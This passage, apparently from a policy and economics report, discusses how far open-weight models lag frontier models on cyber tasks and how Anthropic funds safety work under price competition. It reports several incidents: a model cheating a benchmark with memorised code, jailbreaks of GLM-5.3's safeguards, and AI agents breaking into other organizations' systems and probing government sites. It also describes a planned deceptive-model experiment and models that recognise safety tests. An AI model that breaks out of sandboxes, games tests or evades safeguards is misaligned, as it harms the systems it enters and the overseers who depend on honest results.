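Here i is the money a developer spends on computing to train a model, p is the model's performance on some direct measure, and f is the efficiency with which that spending produces performance. Efficiency combines how much computing a dollar buys with how much performance the training method gets from that computing. Both improve over time, so f rises.

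As efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spender moves ahead again (the performance effect).

Suppose developer A always spends $1 billion on training and developer B always spends $100 million. Pilz and colleagues cite studies in which the price of AI hardware halved about every two years for the same performance, and the computing needed for an image-recognition task halved every nine months. Together, those rates cut the cost of training about 3.6-fold a year. If A has just reached some capability, B can afford it about 1.8 years later, when the cost has fallen to $100 million. By then, A's $1 billion buys training that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

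Pilz and colleagues start with a basic model in which each developer's spending stays constant, all developers benefit equally from better methods, and each can use only the models it trains. They then relax these assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, which should lengthen the lag.

The lags in 2026 were nevertheless only a few months. At the 3.6-fold rate, a four-month lag would mean that the follower uses about two-thirds as much computing power as the leader. Few people think Chinese developers have that much, so these developers are probably getting part of their performance in other ways, such as copying methods or training on the leaders' outputs. Language models may also be improving faster than the older image-recognition figures imply.

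The leader's advantage shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a developer gains almost nothing from spending more on them, so others catch up. Breaking into a weakly defended network may have a similar ceiling. Once a model succeeds every time, a better one adds little for the attacker, and defenders can make the model fail only by improving the network's defenses.

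All of this concerns the cost of training, while the price cuts described earlier lower the cost of running finished models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, or a spy steals them, others can use the model without paying to train it. Publication therefore produces the access effect all at once. In AISI's tests in mid-2026, one full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek has since raised V4-Pro's price.

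### How long is the lag?

Most measures of the lag count the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated attacks such as The Last Ones. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 (June) did about as well as Opus 4.6 (February). On the simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

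CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a February model on security but only a December model overall. CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Measured by | Open-weight models | Compared on | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | First estimate | Index of many benchmarks | 3 |
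| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 |
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Security tests | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short security tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short security tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall capability | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Security tests | About 4 |

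AISI warned in July that its estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat April's jump. GLM-5.3 repeated it on ExploitBench in August, about four months after the original jump.

The lag in practical ability is probably longer than these figures, because developers can train for well-known tests and models may remember the answers. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on security exercises, and the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and found that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined. In some of those runs the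 model had already found the flaw, and closed models use memorized code too.

Long attacks leave less room for such shortcuts, and AISI found a larger gap on them, though it tested only a few. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, takes this as a sign that open-weight models generalize less well. Tests also hide differences between models when the best ones score close to the maximum. Epoch AI found that this had made GPT-5.5 look closer to Mythos Preview than it was.

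The lag may be shorter for attackers than the figures suggest. AISI and CAISI test closed models with their filters switched off, but criminals have to use those models with the filters on. Criminals can also remove most of an open-weight model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple methods that failed against Claude. Claude's developer, Anthropic, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Irregular also reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack tasks. A criminal might therefore get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

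### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation may be one reason the lags are so short. A developer can train its model to imitate a rival's, using the rival model's answers to a large number of questions. This saves much of the cost of working out how to solve the problems and of paying people to write good examples.

The developers of closed models forbid distillation in their terms of service. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nobody outside the companies has checked Anthropic's figures. OpenAI and Anthropic also gain if governments restrict their Chinese rivals.

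Cheaper tokens make distillation cheaper. Sixteen million exchanges of the length assumed earlier for a chat message would cost about $350,000 at GPT-5.5's list prices. Exchanges useful for training are probably much longer, but even 20 times that cost would be $7 million, far less than training a frontier model costs.

However, a developer can't easily use distillation to copy what the other model refuses to do. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's poor results at writing exploits. If Moonshot did train on Claude's answers, Anthropic's filters would have kept most exploits out of them, and only Anthropic's partners had access to Mythos Preview. Restricted access may therefore have slowed distillation, but it did not stop Z.ai, which had its model practice writing exploits directly.

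### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that governments can't hold back the spread of dangerous capabilities for long. As training gets cheaper, they would have to control ever smaller amounts of computing power, and eventually monitor almost everyone who owns a computer. She proposed preparing during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. The leading developer's early models show what is coming, and defenders can use them before attackers have anything comparable.

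In 2024, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues divided possible preparations into measures that prevent harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage. For AI-assisted hacking, examples would be filters on closed models, faster security updates and tested backups. Pilz and colleagues add that governments can prepare only for dangers they know about, and should require the biggest developers to test for such dangers and share the results.

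### What defenders did after April

Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In its September summary, the company did not say how many had been fixed or how many users had installed the fixes.

Firefox is the best-documented success. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mozilla worked with Anthropic all year and that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. But he says Mythos 5.2, released in November, roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1. After seven months of help from the best models available, one of the best-prepared projects still had many flaws to find.

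The usual schedule for fixing software flaws takes up most of a four-month lag. Researchers customarily give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A flaw that a Glasswing partner reported on May 7 could have stayed secret until August 5, and customers would then still have had to install the fix. GLM-5.3 came out that same month.

Late October brought so many disclosures of critical vulnerabilities that some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. He also thinks the strain on emergency security teams could be a sign that the system was working, because more people were fixing flaws. The number of disclosures doesn't show how well defenders used the time, because it includes both flaws that defenders found and reported and flaws that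 were discovered because criminals were already using them.

Many organizations seem to have done little. In December Peter Haigh of the NCSC told them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

### Is the lag long enough to help?

Four months is enough for a browser maker that updates its users' browsers automatically, but far too short for a hospital whose equipment no longer gets updates. New capabilities also arrive before defenders have dealt with the previous ones. Based on a lag of 4 to 6 months, Haigh expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's security skills during 2027. Organizations that hadn't adapted to Mythos Preview by August then had until early 2027 to prepare for much stronger capabilities.

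Attackers may also keep an advantage however long the lag is, because they need only one unrepaired flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working attack. The work took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 in tokens. Pilz and colleagues think biology may favor attackers even more, since a better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed.

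In software, a better model helps defenders because once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can exploit it, whatever model they use. Defenders can also run open-weight models. The advantage therefore depends mostly on how quickly repairs reach users, and the NCSC now advises organizations to install them within hours.

Critics also suspect that restricted access mainly protects incumbents. Anthropic decided who counted as trusted, and its launch partners included some of the world's richest companies. Small software makers and independent researchers received the fixes but could not use the model themselves. Skeptics point out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many security tests, and that no catastrophe followed when OpenAI sold it to everyone.

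Epoch AI reports this argument but doesn't fully accept it, because the tests were too easy to distinguish between the two models. There has also been no catastrophe, but that could be because GPT-5.5's filters prevented one or because the danger was smaller than Anthropic claimed.

The example of GPT-5.5 suggests that filters can replace some of the restrictions. By November Anthropic was selling one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5.2 with strict filters for the public and Mythos 5.2 for organizations that pass its checks. Claude Enterprise customers could also use Mythos 5.2 to scan their own code without passing those checks. From August, organizations that Anthropic turned away could run GLM-5.3 instead, as could attackers.

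## Anthropic: paying for safety and keeping a lead under price competition

Anthropic could choose who used Claude Mythos Preview first because no rival yet had anything like it. For people who worry about AI risk, this is a reason to want a cautious company in front, and to fear a price war that could push it back. The argument has five steps:

1. Safety work costs a developer money and time.
2. A safety-focused developer pays for it from its revenue and its investors' money.
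3. Price competition reduces both.
4. With less money, the developer loses its lead in capability.
5. Without a lead, it has less influence on industry norms, on rivals and on governments.

Anthropic is the obvious company to test this on. All seven founders came from OpenAI and say they wanted to build a company that put safety first, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. In October 2026 Anthropic published detailed accounts in its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public.

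### What safety work costs

Anthropic doesn't disclose what it spends on safety. Wang and Soni found no figure in a draft of the company's prospectus (*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, 2026). Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear.

The only published figures for safety's share of Anthropic's computing cover one week. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced several statistics in September, including how the company divides its computing. From July 13 to 20, safety took about 6% of the computing used for AI research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Its share was about 12% for the part of that research that AI itself drives. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*,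 describes the two figures as a range of 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources. That overstates the share, because neither figure counts the computing used to answer customers' requests. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and says some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

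The accounts allow a rough estimate of safety computing in dollars. Anthropic spent about $9.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was 85%, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. Serving customers therefore cost about $2.5 billion. If the other $7.3 billion all went to research, and the July week was typical, safety computing cost about $440 million in the quarter, or 2.6% of revenue. The true computing figure is probably lower, since some of the $7.3 billion must have been spent on free users, but the estimate excludes salaries.

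Enforcing its rules costs Anthropic sales. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express (2026). That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than its operating loss of $1.26 billion over the same months. Some of these customers will have broken only commercial terms, so only part of the sum is a cost of safety. Anthropic keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, and expects the share to fall as enforcement improves.

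Delays may be the largest cost of safety. In 2026 Anthropic put off the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. It warned in its prospectus that stronger safeguards can delay new models and weaken its competitive position, and said that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, or about 14% a month. If a month's delay had set that growth back by a month, third-quarter revenue would have been about $2 billion lower. That assumption is extreme because existing models stay on sale, but even a quarter of that loss would exceed the estimated cost of safety computing.

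Anthropic's positions also create political problems for it. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article that relays Politico's reporting, lists the risks Anthropic sees in its public statements on safety and regulation. They include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff. The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its tools in certain offensive operations.

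Safety work takes money and time. The computing cost looks small next to Anthropic's revenue, but delays and lost customers could cost several times as much.

### Revenue, losses and commitments

The Indian Express gives the figures for the first half of each year, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives those for the third quarter. The third-quarter computing cost below is the nine-month total minus the first-half cost.

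| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% | 58% |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $693 million | $567 million |

Headlines reported a much larger loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money by issuing instruments that convert into shares, and the value of what it owed their holders rose with the company's value. The operating loss is the better guide to whether the business covers its costs.

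On that measure, Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, made $974 million in the second and lost money again in the third. It blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts, which cost far more than long ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). If Anthropic had paid 11% less for that capacity, it would have broken even. By the company's account, then, the chip shortage hurt its results more that quarter than falling token prices did.

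Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $4.6 billion, or $1.75 for each dollar of revenue. OpenAI's operating loss was much larger in dollars but came to $1.60 per dollar of revenue. Anthropic, which has the stronger reputation for safety, therefore covered a smaller share of its costs with revenue that year. OpenAI doesn't plan to sell shares to the public until 2027 and has not had to publish comparable accounts for 2026.

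Investors have more than covered Anthropic's losses. At the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in total and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the newsletter thezvi's review of the prospectus. On November 19 it sold shares to the public at $83 each, above the range it first proposed. The company's own proceeds were about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Private investors added $26 billion, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). Together with the June balance, these two sums come to about $237 billion.

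Anthropic has also promised to spend several times that. Its amended prospectus lists about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and some running to 2045. Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $269 billion, most of which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Its agreements with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts the SpaceX rate at about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips arrive, which is expected in December. Three months at that rate would cost nearly as much as all of Anthropic's computing did in the third quarter. Anthropic can give SpaceX notice after early 2027, so it isn't bound to spend the full $120.5 billion.

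### Has price competition reduced the money?

According to Ramp, the average price that businesses paid Anthropic per million tokens fell 22% in August and early September, yet its revenue that quarter was 47% higher than in the previous one. Growth had slowed, however, from about 145% the quarter before. Lower prices and summer holidays may each explain some of the slowdown. Thezvi blames several unpopular Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. The accounts don't show how much each cause contributed.

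At an 85% gross margin, serving customers costs Anthropic $15 of every $100 in revenue, which leaves $85 for research, staff and everything else. Suppose Anthropic cuts its prices by 20% and the cost of serving a token stays the same.

| Customers' response | Revenue | Cost of serving | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra tokens | $80 | $15 | $65 |
| 25% more tokens | $100 | $18.75 | $81.25 |
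| 31% more tokens | $104.60 | $19.60 | $85 |

The middle row assumes a price elasticity of 1, about what Ramp's customers showed from August to October. Anthropic would keep its revenue but lose about 4% of the money left over, or roughly $600 million on the third quarter's figures. Cheaper serving could easily make that up. The top row is the dangerous one, because customers already have all the AI they want and simply keep the savings. The same price cut would then cost Anthropic $3.4 billion a quarter.

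Anthropic is exposed to that outcome because its income can fall much faster than its costs. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from customers who pay by usage, and many of them can cut back at any time. If they did, Anthropic would have to pay for computing it didn't need and, like the host with the idle chip, could end up deepening the price war. Jung In Yun, who runs the investment firm Fibonacci Asset Management, told Bloomberg that falling prices could keep revenue from growing as strongly as usage.

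A broader customer base reduces this exposure. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025. Customers outside the five largest supplied 79% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 64% in the first quarter.

Investment has not fallen either. The price cuts began in July, and in November investors still bought $107 billion of Anthropic's shares, including the private sale. The company could absorb a bad year or two. If its prices had fallen 30% and customers had not bought more tokens, its third-quarter operating loss would have been about $5.7 billion, and $237 billion would cover ten years of such losses. Ten years is far too generous as a forecast because of the company's computing commitments. Anthropic is far more likely to run short of money because it promised to buy too much computing than because it spends too much on safety.

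### Does safety spending move with profit?

Nobody outside the company can tell from a single week. The July week fell in a quarter with an operating loss, just after Anthropic's first profitable quarter, and the company has given no spring figure for comparison. Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly, so a comparison may become possible.

Anthropic tripled its computing and cloud spending in 2025, to $7.33 billion, while its operating loss grew from $2.98 billion to $8.06 billion, so its total computing has clearly not followed profit. If safety gets a fairly steady share of research computing, the safety budget would have grown with the money Anthropic raised and would depend more on investors than on customers. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed safety and interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, among the uses of its $65 billion funding round.

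A steady share would not prove a steady commitment. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes safety research as competing with model development for computing, money and skilled staff. When a rival releases a better model, Anthropic's easiest response may be to lend model developers the safety team's chips for a month. Weekly or monthly figures would show this shift, which an annual figure would hide.

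### Is "safety-focused" a fair description?

Anthropic's written safety commitments have become weaker over time. Its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models and committed the company to define each level of risk before it reached the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without publishing the detailed warning signs for the fourth level that the 2023 policy had required. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated, that it had revised the system in October 2024, and that the current policy did set thresholds for the fourth level.

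Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how the company replaced the commitment that could have stopped a model with published safety goals, on which it grades itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

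This is strong evidence that competition weakens restraint, since the company gave competition as its reason. But Kaplan was talking about rivals' models, not their prices, and the American price cuts came five months later.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, saw the same pressure from inside. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. About 80 researchers, executives and academics, including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, signed a harsher statement on the eve of the share sale that called Anthropic reckless.

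Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust can appoint most of the board. Anthropic says this protects its mission from shareholders who want faster profits. Michael Hiltzik objects in his Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders must trust the founders to do the right thing. The arrangement removes one way a price war could reduce safety spending, since angry shareholders can't vote to cut it, but it doesn't lower Anthropic's computing bills.

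### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down in the months when they were cutting prices. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after four of its models got into other organizations' systems during tests. The models could do this because an outside contractor's test environment had internet access it wasn't supposed to have.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In late September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models after further incidents, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It also held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests (Los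 Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026).

These episodes are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. They also make it harder to distinguish a safety-focused developer from the rest, since OpenAI gave up at least as much as Anthropic did. A developer loses little ground by pausing if a rival pauses too.

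However, all of these pauses followed an embarrassing incident or a failed test. Carrying on would have brought risks such as lawsuits and new regulation, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether either company would stop for a danger the public hadn't seen. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sent Anthropic a formal demand for information in October, which shows how immediate those risks were.

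The pauses were also short. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and ten days later the company released a new version of Opus. Wang and Soni explain the release by quoting Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. After the share sale, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". That promise is stronger than any in the February policy, but it includes no number or date that would let anyone check it.

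### How long does a lead last?

The top place on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. A single index exaggerates the importance of these changes, because a model can take first place by a margin too small for any customer to notice. Even so, no developer has held a lead long enough to base its plans on keeping it.

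If Anthropic's policy is to pause only when it is well ahead, and the leader changes every seven weeks, the company will rarely meet its condition for pausing. A one-month delay, like the one in 2026, could by itself lose it first place.

Keeping a lead depends less on money than the argument assumes. In 2024 Anthropic was the smallest and least well-financed of the companies building frontier models, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, yet its Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable model on sale. In 2025 it had about a third of OpenAI's revenue, and the following spring it produced Mythos Preview. Money is still necessary, since no small company could sign contracts on this scale, but beyond some level more money does not guarantee a lead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's commercial lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google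 planned to raise $80 billion.

Customers pay more for Claude than for OpenAI's models. Based on Ramp's figures, Anthropic's average price per token was about 1.5 times OpenAI's at the start of August and 1.9 times in early September. If the ratio stayed at 1.9 until late September, October's price changes would have raised it to about 2.7. Anthropic therefore did not match all of OpenAI's price cuts.

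Part of this premium comes from which models customers buy. OpenAI sells many tokens from its cheap Luna models, which lowers its average price, while Anthropic's customers use more of its expensive models. A closer comparison is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 on coding at about half the price per token.

Buyers switching to cheaper models, discounts for the largest customers, open-weight models and new closed models from rivals could all erode what remains of Anthropic's price premium. Meta released one such closed model, Muse Wonder, in the autumn and says it matches Claude at coding and at financial and legal questions.

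However, Anthropic's customers are becoming less likely to leave. More than half of those who spend at least $100,000 a year now use both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. A company that has built its work around Claude Code won't switch over a price difference of a few cents, or because a rival topped an index for seven weeks. This kind of commercial position can outlast a lead in capability, so Anthropic could keep paying for safety work even if its models fell to second place.

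### Do buyers pay for safety?

Anthropic's prospectus describes building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI as a collective responsibility and adds that "the market will reward it". If that is right, Anthropic's higher price is partly a payment for safety, and price competition threatens the company much less than it threatens sellers of interchangeable tokens. A hospital or bank that can't judge a model's safety may reasonably treat a reputation for care and a high price as signs of quality.

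The evidence is thin, and Anthropic told the same investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Its large customers kept spending more through the third quarter, after the break-ins became public, and each of the five largest spent a record amount. They may have trusted how Anthropic handled the incidents, or cared mainly about how well Claude writes code. They also had no obviously safer alternative, since OpenAI had similar incidents in the same months.

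Buyers also have little reason to pay for some kinds of safety. A company benefits directly from a model that doesn't delete its files, but it gains almost nothing from one that refuses to help a stranger attack someone else, and a filter that sometimes blocks legitimate work is a nuisance. The market can reward reliability without rewarding the precautions that protect outsiders, which the lead is supposed to fund.

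### Does a lead bring influence?

Anthropic was far from the largest AI developer when it wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known example of its influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar safety policies, as Amodei had hoped when he spoke of a "race to the top". Anthropic's ideas and reputation probably contributed more to this than its position in the industry. Amodei also testified to the US Senate in July 2023, when the public knew ChatGPT far better than Claude.

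Anthropic's lead has not given it much power over governments. In 2026 it had some of the best models in the world and was for a time the most valuable AI developer, but it still fell out with the Pentagon. When Amodei called for regulation in September, President Trump rejected new rules and dismissed fears about AI as a hoax.

Project Glasswing is better evidence for the argument, because a company six months behind would have had no early access to offer. That kind of influence depends on being first, even if only for a few weeks.

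Anthropic also claims that safety research itself needs powerful models. Vox reported in 2023 that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was planning a version of Claude that would publicly aim to answer helpfully but secretly aim to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then test whether standard training removed the deception. An experiment like this needs a capable model that researchers can retrain, but not the best model in the world. A developer in third place could run it, and so could a university with an open-weight model. Anthropic's claim is stronger for dangers that appear only in the newest models, such as the ability to recognize a safety test, which Anthropic says limits its own evaluations.

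### Does a lead speed up the race?

A company that stays ahead to make AI safer also gives its rivals a lead to chase. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's concession that this could carry AI "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

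Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Time magazine estimates that this probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. That is a fair argument against holding back alone, but it doesn't show that leading slows competitors down. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

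### Rules that bind everyone

Binding rules would remove much of the reason to want a particular company in the lead. If every developer had to spend 2.6% of its revenue on safety computing, all of them could raise prices by about that much without losing customers to one another. Similarly, a developer that pauses for three months on its own may lose first place, but if all of them pause, their order stays the same and none loses revenue to a rival.

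Support for pacing frontier development has grown inside the industry. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that in July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier", and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In his essay, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Thezvi notes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but treats the rest of the plan as a task for the whole industry.

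Commercial pressure makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. In June, before the price cuts, Fortune (2026) called a coordinated pause unlikely, as three of the main developers were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic now has public shareholders and around $900 billion of commitments that assume rapid growth, so a long pause would leave it paying for chips it had agreed not to use fully. The contracts it signed to keep up with its rivals could be a bigger obstacle to slowing down than token prices.

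Rules that bound only American companies would not cover Chinese developers a few months behind, and would shorten any lead the Americans had. American developers therefore have a reason to resist such rules, or to ask for them only if China accepts the same ones.
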